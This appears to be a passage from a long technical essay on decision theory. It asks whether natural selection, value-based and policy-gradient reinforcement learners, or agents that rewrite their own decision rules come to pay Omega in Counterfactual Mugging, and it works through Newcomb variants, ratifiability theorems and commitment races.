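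No policy does better, because expected output is a sum with one term for each signal, and an organism can maximise each term separately. The best policy and the best act coincided in ordinary decisions for the same reason. Okasha also proves the converse, that a policy that chooses an inferior act for some signal loses output that it cannot make up elsewhere. The fittest policies are therefore exactly those that choose, for each signal, an act that is best given that signal.

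This result is about behaviour, so an animal that climbs whenever it is alarmed satisfies it without having any beliefs. The philosophers Peter Brown and Patrick Maher had argued that an agent should update by conditional probability, but they assumed that it would then maximise expected utility according to its new beliefs. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* drops that assumption, so its result covers every way of combining a rule for revising beliefs with a rule for choosing acts.

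The proof requires that the payoff in a state depend only on the act taken in that state, and this condition fails in Counterfactual Mugging. If the signal is Omega's request, paying contributes −$50 to the "request" term of the expected payoff and $5,000 to the "no request" term. An agent that chooses the best act given the request refuses, which saves the $50 and loses the $5,000.

Counting Omega's forecast as part of the state doesn't help. "Heads, and Omega expects payment" would be one state and "heads, and Omega expects refusal" another. The payoff would then depend only on the state and the act. But the proof compares two policies using the same probabilities for both, and here the probabilities of the states would depend on the policy.

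So Okasha's theorem is consistent with the evolutionary argument for UDT. The theorem applies to parts of the environment, such as snakes and weather, that don't respond to an animal's dispositions, while the evolutionary argument depends on creatures that do. But it does rule out a common inference, that selection produces updateless agents because it acts on policies.

Okasha acknowledges an exception for risks that the whole population shares, such as a harsh winter. Average output then no longer predicts which type will spread, and a non-Bayesian way of updating might do better. The biologist Alan Grafen and the economist Philip Curry have proposed measuring an act by the share of the population's total reproduction that it brings. This would restore the result, but Okasha doubts that an organism could keep track of that share. He also admits that people are notoriously poor at estimating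 conditional probabilities, which is a little surprising if updating was useful to their ancestors.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

Unlike natural selection, many learning algorithms don't respond to all the effects of a disposition. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out acts, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The standard theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the act. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study environments in which the reward and the next state also depend directly on the agent's policy, which they call *Newcomblike decision processes*.

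Their everyday example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The experiment might show that careful driving prevents many accidents and adds little to travel times. But if the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that these cars give way and will cut in front of them. Journeys will take much longer than the experiment predicted, because it measured the effect of driving carefully on a single day and not the effect of a policy of careful driving, to which other drivers respond.

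Bell and colleagues look at value-based learners, which keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward that follows each act in each state. In a problem with a single step, the learner revises the Q-value of the act it has just taken by the rule

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) · old *Q* + *α* · reward

where *α* is the learning rate. If *α* is 0.1 and the old value is 5, a reward of 15 raises it to 6. In longer problems the learner also adds the discounted value of the state it reaches next.

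The learner then needs a way to turn Q-values into choices. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the act with the highest Q-value, except for a small fraction *ε* of the time, when it tries something else. A *softmax* learner takes every act with some probability and favours those with higher Q-values. This preference gets stronger as a setting called the temperature falls. Both learners usually explore a lot at first and less later.

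The paper's version of Newcomb's problem shows how such a learner goes wrong. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability *p*. The predictor knows *p* but not what the agent will do on a given occasion, and fills the opaque box with probability *p*. Taking only the opaque box earns 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty. Taking both boxes earns 15 if the opaque box is full and 5 if it is empty.

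| Chance of taking one box | Average for taking one | Average for taking both | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so a learner that begins with even odds will take both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the average earnings from both choices fall by the same amount. Taking both still earns more, so the learner continues until it earns 5 a round instead of the 10 it could have earned.

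This is a failure of *credit assignment*, the way a learning rule determines which past acts a reward strengthens. Each time the agent takes one box, it slightly raises the chance that the box is full on all occasions, including those when it takes both. But the learner credits a full box to whichever act it took that time.

### Which policies a learner can settle on

A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every act it takes with positive probability has the highest true value, given that the agent is following that policy. In the Newcomb example, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. If the agent always takes one box, that box is always full, and taking both would earn 15 instead of 10.

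Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it must converge to a strongly ratifiable one. They assume that the learner comes to take the acts with the highest Q-values almost all the time, and that if its policy converges, its Q-values converge to the true values under that policy. Suppose the policy converged to one that sometimes takes an inferior act. That act's Q-value would end up below a better act's, so the learner would stop taking it, which contradicts the supposition.

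The theorem's assumptions hold quite widely. Three common methods (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA) learn accurate values, as the theorem requires, if the learner keeps trying every act, uses suitable learning rates, and faces an environment that responds smoothly to changes in its policy. The theorem also covers a neural network that estimates the values, if its estimates converge to the true ones. It does not cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, or selection among a population of agents.

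Ratifiability comes from philosophy, where some hold that a decision is rational only if the chosen act looks best on the supposition that one has made that decision. Others dispute this principle, but a learner follows it in the limit anyway, because it repeatedly compares acts while its policy stays nearly fixed.

When an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent that uses the same policy, its policy is ratifiable exactly when the pair forms a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a prisoner's dilemma where helping takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 3, always helping earns 2 points against a copy and never helping earns 0. But whatever policy the players share, each is 1 point better off on each occasion if it doesn't help, so a value-based learner that settles down will settle on never helping. Advocates of the competition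 argument may be right that agents which cooperate with their copies will prosper, but this kind of training would not produce such agents.

The theorem also does not ensure that a learner finds the best ratifiable policy. Consider a coordination game in which two copies earn 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. The three ratifiable policies are always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability one third. A learner that has settled on *b* would gain nothing by trying *a* while the other copy still chose *b*.

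Learners can sometimes do well even when rewards depend on their policy. When a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows its policy, its best policy is to choose each move with equal probability, and some value-based learners learn to do this. Bell and colleagues also expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike. For example, a self-driving car's surroundings respond mostly to what it does on the road, not to its overall policy.

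### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues show that every environment that responds smoothly to the policy has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may still fail to reach one. Their example is Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976. Death will come for the agent tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and has chosen the city by predicting the agent's policy. The agent earns 10 if it avoids him and 0 if not. If it stays in Damascus with probability *d*, staying is worth 10(1 − *d*) and fleeing is worth 10*d*. The two are equal only at *d* = 1/2, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. An agent that always goes to the same city earns nothing.

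An ε-greedy learner cannot settle on even odds, because it always strongly favors one city. While it mostly stays in Damascus, Death waits there, so the learner's few trips to Aleppo go very well. The learner then starts to prefer Aleppo, and Death goes there instead.

A softmax learner can do better if its temperature falls slowly. To test this, Bell and colleagues changed the rewards so that meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0. With these rewards, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They tested many cooling speeds, running the learner at least 20,000 times at each, for 5,000 rounds per run. The learner reliably found the policy when the cooling was slow enough. The success rate changed sharply near the speed at which the temperature falls with the square root of the number of rounds.

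Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner settle on a policy. In what Bell and colleagues call the Repellor Problem, an agent chooses among three acts, and the only ratifiable policy is to take each a third of the time. Near that policy, the rewards are higher for whichever act the learner already takes slightly more often, so the learner moves further away from it. They prove that a slowly cooling softmax learner will, with probability one, never settle on any policy in this problem.

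They suspect that the same happens in a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses moves with the same probabilities as the learner. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. They have no proof, but in five runs of an ε-greedy learner, its preferred move kept changing, at longer and longer intervals. The best policy is to play the same move every time, which always draws and so averages 0. This policy isn't ratifiable, because if the move is rock, for example, paper would beat the opponent. Playing each move with equal probability is ratifiable but averages −3. The ε-greedy learner plays mostly one move at any given time, so it averages close to 0 even though it never settles. A learner that doesn't converge therefore doesn't always do worse than one that does.

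Some learners, such as ε-greedy ones, eventually take whichever act they currently favour almost every time, though the favoured act can change. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps taking each of several acts a fixed share of the time, each of those acts must be equally good when the learner always takes it. In the Newcomb example, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, so such a learner could not keep doing each half the time.

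### Counterfactual Mugging as a learning problem

The theorem applies directly to Counterfactual Mugging once we write the problem as a Newcomblike decision process. Each round begins with a coin toss. After tails, Omega asks the agent for $100, and the agent pays or refuses. After heads, the agent makes no choice, and Omega gives it $10,000 with a probability equal to its chance of paying after tails.

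| Chance of paying when asked | Average after heads | Value of paying after tails | Value of refusing after tails | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | −$100 | $0 | $4,950 |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | −$100 | $0 | $2,475 |
| 0 | $0 | −$100 | $0 | $0 |

The values after tails are the same in every row. Refusing is better by $100 whatever the agent's policy, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to refuse every time. If a value-based learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, it will settle on that one. It also won't keep switching between the two acts, as it would in Death in Damascus, because refusing doesn't become less attractive the more the agent does it.

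The learner does receive the information it would need. As it refuses more often, its average reward after heads drops from $10,000 towards zero, and so does the Q-value for that state. But the learner has no choice to make after heads, so the lower value doesn't change its behavior. It cannot attribute the loss to its refusals, which happen in different rounds.

Giving more weight to the future doesn't help either, as long as Omega reads the agent's policy and does not judge it by past payments. The learner then adds the same discounted value of the next round to the values of paying and refusing, so the gap between them remains $100.

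A learner that never stops experimenting earns more here than one that gradually stops. If it pays at random a tenth of the time, Omega rewards it after a tenth of the heads, and it averages $495 a round. Its income falls towards zero if it explores less in order to exploit what it has learned.

A learner that stops exploring early can behave differently. Bell and colleagues call a policy *weakly ratifiable* if all the acts it takes have the same value, regardless of the value of the acts it doesn't take. They show that if a learner stops exploring and its policy converges, that policy must still be weakly ratifiable. Any policy that always takes the same act in a given state trivially meets this condition, so always paying Omega and always taking one box in Newcomb's problem are both weakly ratifiable. Paying Omega half the time is not, because paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth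 $0.

Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 starts with a Q-value of −500 for both acts and always takes the act with the higher value. If it happens to pay the first time, the value of paying rises to −460. Refusing still has a value of −500, so the learner keeps paying, and the value of paying climbs towards −100. It never learns that refusing costs nothing. Even a few experiments might not change its behaviour, because once the value of paying is about −100, the learner would have to refuse 16 times before the value of refusing rose above that.

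If both values start at zero, a single payment lowers the value of paying to −10, and the learner refuses from then on. So whether a learner without exploration ends up paying depends on its initial values and which actions it happens to try. Its rewards after heads don't affect this, so the learner that began at −500 would still pay even if Omega never gave anyone money.

### Repeating what has worked

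A simpler argument for the same result does not use Q-values. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards in earlier problems with a similar structure. Psychologists call this principle the law of effect. Oesterheld argues that such an agent behaves as EDT recommends.

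An agent that compares its past results averages the rewards it received when it took a given act. With enough experience, this average approaches the expected reward conditional on taking the act, which is the quantity that EDT maximises. The agent does not need to judge whether the act caused the reward. If a predictor that has been right 99% of the time fills the boxes, the agent will have received far more when it took one box than when it took both, so it will take one.

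This seems to conflict with the learner that ended up taking both boxes, but the two cases differ in what the predictor forecasts. In the example from Bell and colleagues, the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not how the agent will act on a given occasion, so the act gives no information about whether the box is full on that occasion. If the predictor forecasts the act itself, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, as Bell and colleagues point out, and a standard learner can solve it. With their payoffs and a predictor that is right with probability *r*, taking one box earns 10*r* on average and taking both earns 15 − 10*r*, so a value-based learner will take one box whenever *r* is above three quarters.

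Bell and colleagues think that, for AI, a predictor is more likely to predict the probabilities of an agent's choices than the choices themselves. A program can make choices that are random for practical purposes, but anyone with its source code can work out the odds. Still, both kinds of predictor could exist, so we can't say whether reinforcement learners take one box or both without knowing which kind they trained with.

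An older paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), tested unmodified learning algorithms, including SARSA, on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms learned to choose the acts with the highest expected utility. The paper concludes that the choice of what to reward, and how, matters most to what an agent decides.

For Counterfactual Mugging, the kind of predictor makes no difference. An agent that consults its past results when Omega asks for money will find that it lost $100 every time it paid and lost nothing when it refused. The rounds in which the coin landed heads don't help it choose, because it neither paid nor refused in them. It therefore refuses, like any EDT agent that has updated on tails. So the same learner, trained in the same way, can take one box in Newcomb's problem and refuse to pay in Counterfactual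 Mugging.

| Problem | Values once the learner has settled | What it does | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, predictor always forecasts the act | One box 10, both 5 | Takes one | Take one |
| Newcomb, predictor knows only the probabilities | One box 0, both 5 | Takes both | Take one |
| Counterfactual Mugging, either kind of predictor | Pay −$100, refuse $0 | Refuses | Pay |

If a trained agent takes one box in an experiment, that may show only that taking one box was correlated with full boxes during training. It is very weak evidence about whether the agent would give up money to benefit a branch it is not in.

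A learner could avoid this result by comparing policies instead of acts. If an agent labelled each round with the policy it was following at the time, it would record an average of $4,950 for the policy of paying and nothing for refusing, so doing what had worked would mean paying. Bell and colleagues suggest training a program to estimate the reward of a whole policy, which avoids the problem in principle, though they say its practicality remains to be seen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. The agent it describes, designed for simple Newcomb-like problems, considers a range of probability distributions and plans for the one under which it would do worst.

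The source of the reward also matters. The values of −$100 and $0 assume that the learner's reward is the money it gains or loses. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score assigned by an overseer, based on the expected value of the agent's act. The agent's behaviour then depends on two decision theories, its own and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. An overseer who judged a payment to Omega by the odds before the toss would score it at $4,950, and an ordinary value-based learner would learn to pay. The overseer would be doing the updateless reasoning, while the learner would only be repeating what had earned it high scores.

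A value-based learner may also end up paying if it can bind itself before the toss. Suppose it can sign a contract to pay, and Omega makes its forecast after seeing whether it has signed. Signing then has an average reward of $4,950, against $0 for not signing, so the learner will come to sign every time. But if Omega makes its forecast earlier, from the learner's general tendency to sign, then signing on this occasion doesn't change the chance of a reward after heads. Signing therefore lowers the learner's average reward by $50, and it learns not to sign.

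## The case that reflection, not training, makes agents updateless

A value-based learner comes to sign a contract with Omega only after many rounds in which signing earned it money. An agent that can reason about its own future can work out, before it ever meets Omega, that it would gain by being the kind of agent that pays, and change itself accordingly. Advocates of a third position therefore think training matters less than it seems. Evolution or reinforcement learning may well produce agents that follow CDT or EDT, but on this view, an agent that can examine and revise how it decides will make itself updateless for future cases.

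### Choosing a rule in advance

An agent can use its current decision rule to choose which rule to follow in future. Suppose a CDT agent expects to meet Omega next week and can rewrite its decision procedure today. If it leaves the procedure unchanged, it will refuse to pay when asked, Omega will predict this, and the game will be worth nothing. If it rewrites the procedure so that it will pay, Omega will predict this too, and the game will be worth $4,950. CDT recommends the rewrite because the rewrite causes the gain.

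Soares and Fallenstein give an example that needs no predictor. Someone is about to copy an agent, which will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 3 and the other player 0. A CDT agent that stays as it is will defect, and so will its copy, so it expects to score 1. If it modifies itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will inherit the change and it will score 2. Once the copy exists, CDT no longer recommends the change, because each agent treats the other's choice as independent of its own, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does. The agent has the same goals at both times but a different view of what its choice can affect.

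The argument depends on how the agent scores the rules it compares. An EDT agent could score them by how well they do in each future situation, given what it would believe in that situation. EDT would score highest, because it picks the act with the highest expected value under those beliefs. But any rule scores highest when judged by its own standard. Advocates say that the agent should use the expected values it assigns now, since it is choosing now. The two sides of the coin then still have equal weight, and the rule of paying is ahead by $4,950.

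Advocates also object that a CDT agent's earlier and later judgements conflict. An agent can reasonably change course when it learns something new. Someone who sets out for a shop and turns back on hearing that it is closed only ever meant to go if it was open. But a CDT agent facing Omega is more like someone who meant to go even if the shop was closed, then went home on hearing that it was.

An agent might gain little by rewriting itself if the change covers only one unlikely problem. In a dialogue in the discussion of *can you control the past*, Alice proposes that she and Bob commit now to taking one box. Bob doesn't object, but thinks it won't help much because they are so unlikely to face that exact problem. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting Omega, a promise to pay is worth about half a cent. The agent has more reason to rewrite itself if it adopts a general rule,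 which would also apply to drivers in deserts, blackmailers and trading partners who can judge its character.

### Why the agent does not change back

When Omega announces that the coin landed tails and asks for $100, the rewritten agent could reconsider. But it would use its new rule, which ranks policies by their expected value before the toss. By that rule, paying is still worth $4,950 and going back to CDT is worth nothing, so the agent pays.

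Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove a formal version of this step in *Understanding Trust*. In their terms, a set of an agent's properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them later. In their model, some actions rewrite what the agent will do in other situations. For every policy that includes such an action, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. Under this second policy, the agent only pretends to rewrite itself, then acts as the rewritten agent would have. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so an agent that has already chosen the best policy cannot gain by rewriting itself.

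The condition on rewards is essential because an environment could punish agents for staying the same. The result shows only that the agent has no reason to prefer a change, not that it would resist one. It also assumes that the agent works out its whole policy in a single calculation, which Demski and colleagues consider unrealistic for a powerful agent.

Their second theorem covers agents that choose one act at a time, but it assumes that these agents coordinate well with themselves, which Dai's first version of UDT could fail to do. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, and look for narrower ones. At least one advocate of the informal argument concedes that much of it fails for agents with limited time and computing power, which includes every real agent.

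### Predictions made before the rewrite

A CDT agent has no reason to commit itself once Omega has scanned it, and the same limit applies to rewriting itself. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent which rewrites itself at time *t* will afterward do whatever would have been best according to its causal reasoning at *t*. It will do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* but badly in those that began earlier.

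Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at noon on Monday. It expects to play two games with Omega on Friday, each with its own fair coin. For the early game, Omega copied the agent's code on Sunday and used the copy to forecast whether the agent would pay. For the late game, Omega will examine the agent on Wednesday. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns on Monday to Omega having forecast on Sunday that it would pay. The agent can choose among four rewrites, and the table gives the dollar value it assigns to each.

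| Rewrite chosen on Monday | Early game | Late game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in both | 5,000*p* − 50 | 4,950 | 5,000*p* + 4,900 |
| Pay only in the late game | 5,000*p* | 4,950 | 5,000*p* + 4,950 |
| Pay only in the early game | 5,000*p* − 50 | 0 | 5,000*p* − 50 |
| Pay in neither | 5,000*p* | 0 | 5,000*p* |

Whatever *p* is, the agent calculates that resolving to pay in the early game would lower its expected total by $50, so it modifies itself to pay in the late game but makes an exception for the early one. In Newcomb's problem, the same kind of exception would be worth $1,000, the amount in the transparent box. But Omega foresaw the exception on Sunday, so the agent will win nothing in the early game even if the coin lands heads. The two games together are worth $4,950 to this agent, whereas one that had been updateless from the start would have expected $9,900.

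*Son of CDT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the resulting agent. It acts as if it controlled only things that are both logically correlated with its decisions and effects of its creation. Any agents it builds will keep the original cut-off. The cut-off is causal rather than a date, so a game still counts as early if Omega makes its forecast on Thursday from an old copy of the code.

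An EDT agent has a reason to commit itself at any time before it learns how the coin landed, so it would commit to paying in the early game too. It would treat that choice as evidence that Omega had used its copy of the agent to predict payment, and so would value the commitment at the full $4,950.

Either agent also carries forward the beliefs it had on Monday. If it had read that morning that the coin for the late game had already landed tails, it would give heads no weight when choosing its new policy. It would then refuse Omega even if it followed that policy strictly. The same is true if the coin is a mathematical fact that the agent has already worked out. An agent that reflects late will therefore build more of these exceptions into its policy than one that reflects early. Advocates accept this, but point out that there are only finitely many exceptions.

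The causal limit hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail to exploit it. It could matter for software, because someone may have kept the original code. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has such a copy. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. A CDT agent offered the chance beforehand to make itself refuse would decline, because if the simulated copy gives in, the threat will come anyway and paying will be cheaper than refusing. It would even spend $49 million to avoid the change that could have protected it, if it were certain that the simulation would give in.

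### Good dispositions and irrational acts

One can accept that a CDT agent would rewrite itself in this way and still deny that paying Omega is rational, as Wolfgang Schwarz does in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face such a threat again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are seldom threatened. Schwarz replies that this victim has already been threatened and can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He grants that a disposition to refuse may be worth having, but thinks acting on it here would be a mistake.

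FDT's supporters answer that agents who follow it end up better off. Schwarz says this depends on how we measure success. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay lose a dollar and those who refuse are ruined. Refusers may do better over a whole lifetime, and he agrees that an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should take this into account. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them.

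Schwarz's engineer could also leave the agent's decision theory alone and change its desires, as selection may have done by making people averse to breaking promises. For example, a CDT agent that is too proud to submit will refuse to pay a blackmailer. A self-revising agent could likewise give itself a strong desire to pay Omega. So even if the reflection argument correctly predicts what the agent will do, we can't infer from it whether the agent will change its decision theory or its desires.

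Schwarz raises a further problem for FDT with a case he calls Procreation. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born. He values even a miserable life, so FDT recommends that he have children. The reflection argument avoids this result when it starts from CDT. A CDT agent that rewrote itself would make an exception for this case, because nothing it does now can affect its father's choice.

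The objection about irrational acts does not undermine the prediction that an agent will edit its own code if it can. A CDT agent has good causal reasons to make itself irrational in this sense, and the edit will then control what it does. But the objection does matter for an agent that can only resolve to pay. When Omega asks for the money, that agent can question why its earlier wishes should count, and may conclude that they don't.

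Advocates reply that the objection is circular, because people who wish they could pay Omega but believe that rationality forbids it have already accepted CDT's definition of rationality. They argue that if the purpose of a decision theory is to get good results, an agent should adopt the theory it now expects to produce the best ones. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* adds that the rewards in these cases can come from people with ordinary motives, not only from an alien who happens to favour irrational people. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, has a selfish reason to want a passenger who will pay.

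Another reply, from a commenter on Schwarz's review, is that the person weighing the threat may be only an imagined victim, since the blackmailer has to imagine how the victim would respond in order to decide whether to make the threat. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that no choice of his could make him merely hypothetical. He also admits that neither side can prove its view of the blackmail case from premises the other accepts.

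### Commitment as a separate question

Some of the disagreement may come from treating two questions as one. CDT and EDT are theories of which act is rational now, while LDT can be read as a theory of which commitments are worth making. On this reading, an agent can resolve once and for all to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It will then behave much as UDT recommends, and can still agree with Schwarz that some of those acts are irrational taken alone. Philosophers have long been interested in what an agent would have wanted to commit to, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* cites Gauthier (1989) and Meacham (2010).

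A variant of a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill shows how much such a resolve could demand. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes that a long-dead predictor left behind. Taking the right-hand box will spray glitter over the room, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take it even on seeing a bomb inside, and otherwise it contains a bomb. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. Before looking, an agent would probably prefer to commit to the left-hand box, since it would avoid the cleaning with only a minute risk of death. If it then looks and sees a bomb, keeping the commitment will kill it. On the commitment reading, the agent made a good bet and was extremely unlucky, and nobody has to call its last act rational.

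Whether a person could keep such a commitment is a question for psychology. People do get up early because they decided to the night before, but choosing to burn to death because of an earlier decision would be much harder. An agent that has rewritten its own code to keep the commitment does not have to rely on willpower.

The philosophical literature on choice over time distinguishes two ways to handle such conflicts. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want later and plans around it. It foresees that it would refuse Omega, so it never plans to pay, and it always acts as planned. A *resolute* chooser makes the better plan, which is to pay, and keeps to it. The sophisticated chooser is consistent without paying, which weakens the charge that CDT agents contradict themselves. But if it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would still have a reason to become an agent that pays.

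### What an early commitment gives up

An agent that fixes its policy early has to rely on what it knows at that point. This is usually no disadvantage, because the agent can choose a policy of updating. Defenders of updateless choice stress this when critics describe updateless agents as afraid of information.

Updating on what it learns can hurt an agent when others can exploit the way it responds. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if they crash, each loses 10. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash. But an opponent who expects this will go straight, so the driver who waits will swerve and lose 1.

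A driver might instead commit to going straight before learning anything about the opponent. If the opponent swerves with probability *q*, committing has an expected value of *q* − 10(1 − *q*), which is better than losing 1 when *q* is above 9/11, or about 82%. If each driver thinks the other is 95% likely to swerve, each expects to gain 0.45 by committing. Both then commit and lose 10, the worst possible outcome for each, even though each followed the policy that looked best under its prior.

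Researchers call this a *commitment race*. Each driver has a reason to commit before thinking hard about the other, since careful thought might reveal that the other has already committed, which would make the driver want to swerve. An agent doesn't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to ignore. Others can exploit that decision if it depends on everything the agent has learned, and otherwise the agent is following the policy it would have chosen before learning anything.

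Some defenders think a good updateless agent would not be so easy to bully. Against an opponent that always goes straight, it could go straight too with some small probability. With these payoffs, any probability above 1 in 11 would leave the bully worse off on average than if both had swerved. An opponent that foresaw this would have no reason to bully. But an opponent that committed to going straight without foreseeing it would still crash some of the time, and one with a different idea of fair play might have committed to punishing this kind of resistance.

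### Degrees of updatelessness

An agent can also be updateless about some information and not about the rest. With two coins, it could update on both results when choosing its policy, on only one, or on neither. An agent that updates only on the first coin is neither more nor less updateless than one that updates only on the second, so there is no single scale from updating to UDT. With more kinds of information, the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

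One proposal is that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, even in a commitment race, and they would still pay Omega if an ordinary coin landed tails. They would do badly if Omega used a mathematical fact as its coin, though supporters expect such cases to be rare. Critics doubt that every agent would draw the same line between calculation and observation, or that all agents would accept the restriction if some could gain by committing themselves before thinking the matter through.

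Competition does not clearly favour any one degree of updatelessness. An agent that relies entirely on its prior has a high average return but a good chance of ruin, like the payers who all share one coin. Always adapting to what others do avoids the worst conflicts, but others may exploit an agent that does this until it has little left. How updateless an agent becomes may depend largely on how it was trained and what it happened to believe when it first thought about the question.

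Intelligence alone may not be enough for agents to solve these problems, though many people expect it to be. Becoming more skilled at Go helps an agent beat a human, whose ability stays the same, but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Reaching agreements with equally capable agents may be more like playing the copy. Smarter agents would find better ways to cooperate, but they would also find better ways to take advantage of each other, so optimists have to show that the ability to cooperate grows faster.

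## Which learning signals can reward paying

Training partly determines how updateless an agent is when it starts to reflect on its own decisions. Value-based learners learn to refuse to pay Omega because they never connect what they do after tails with the money they receive after heads. But the theorem of Bell and colleagues does not cover methods that adjust the policy directly, and some of those methods learn to pay.

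### The slope that a learner needs

As before, each round has a new fair coin, and after heads Omega gives the learner $10,000 with a probability equal to *q*, its chance of paying when asked. The learner's average reward per round is

*J*(*q*) = 0.5 × 10,000*q* − 0.5 × 100*q* = 4,950*q*

The slope of this line is +4,950, so raising *q* by one percentage point adds $49.50 a round. The heads rounds contribute +5,000 to the slope and the tails rounds −50. A learner that followed the slope uphill would end up paying every time.

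Policy-gradient learners try to estimate this slope from experience. In the stripped-down version that *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* presents, a probability distribution generates candidate solutions, and the learner adjusts the distribution to make high-reward candidates more likely. REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient method, treats each act as a candidate. It multiplies the reward by the act's *score*, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the act's probability rises with *q*. The score is 1/*q* for paying and −1/(1 − *q*) for refusing. After tails, the average of reward times score is

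*q* × (−100) × 1/*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0 × (−1/(1 − *q*)) = −100

After heads the agent takes no action, so there is no score to multiply by the $10,000, and the money has no effect on the estimate. Half the rounds contribute −100 and half contribute nothing, so the average estimate is −50. The learner therefore lowers *q* until it always refuses.

The 5,000 is missing because the usual derivation takes a shortcut. The probability of a whole round is the product of the probabilities of the coin's result, the agent's act and Omega's response, and each factor that depends on *q* should contribute a score. The standard formula includes only the scores of the agent's acts, because in an ordinary environment nothing else depends on the agent's policy. Here Omega's payment also has probability *q*, and its score of 1/*q* would add 0.5 × *q* × 10,000 × 1/*q* = 5,000. A learner with an accurate model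 of Omega could put this term back, but a learner couldn't tell from the rewards alone that the term exists.

Most programs adjust an unbounded number and calculate *q* from it with a logistic curve. This multiplies both slopes by *q*(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.5, the estimate is −12.5 and the true slope is about +1,238. Learning slows as *q* approaches zero but never changes direction.

Many learners also subtract a *baseline*, such as their average reward so far, from every reward. This brings money from heads rounds into the calculation. At *q* = 0.5 the average reward is $2,475, so after tails, paying counts as −2,575 and refusing as −2,475. But the baseline lowers the value of both acts equally, so the average estimate is still −50. A baseline changes how noisy the estimate is without changing its average. Shen (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Cont’d*, lists constant baselines among the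 ways to reduce the variance of policy-gradient estimates.

### Comparing whole policies

*Evolution strategies* avoid the problem because they don't credit acts at all. They make several slightly altered versions of the current policy, let each one play, and shift the policy towards the alterations that earned more. According to *Evolving Stable Strategies* (2017), these methods use only the total reward at the end of a run, while reinforcement learning algorithms require a reward signal at every step. If one version pays with probability *q* + *δ* and another with probability *q* − *δ*, the estimated slope is on average

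[4,950(*q* + *δ*) − 4,950(*q* − *δ*)] / 2*δ* = 4,950

An evolution strategy estimates the true slope of expected reward even though the agent doesn't act in the heads rounds, because the money from those rounds still counts towards the total of the version that earned it. It is in effect a policy-gradient method whose candidates are whole policies.

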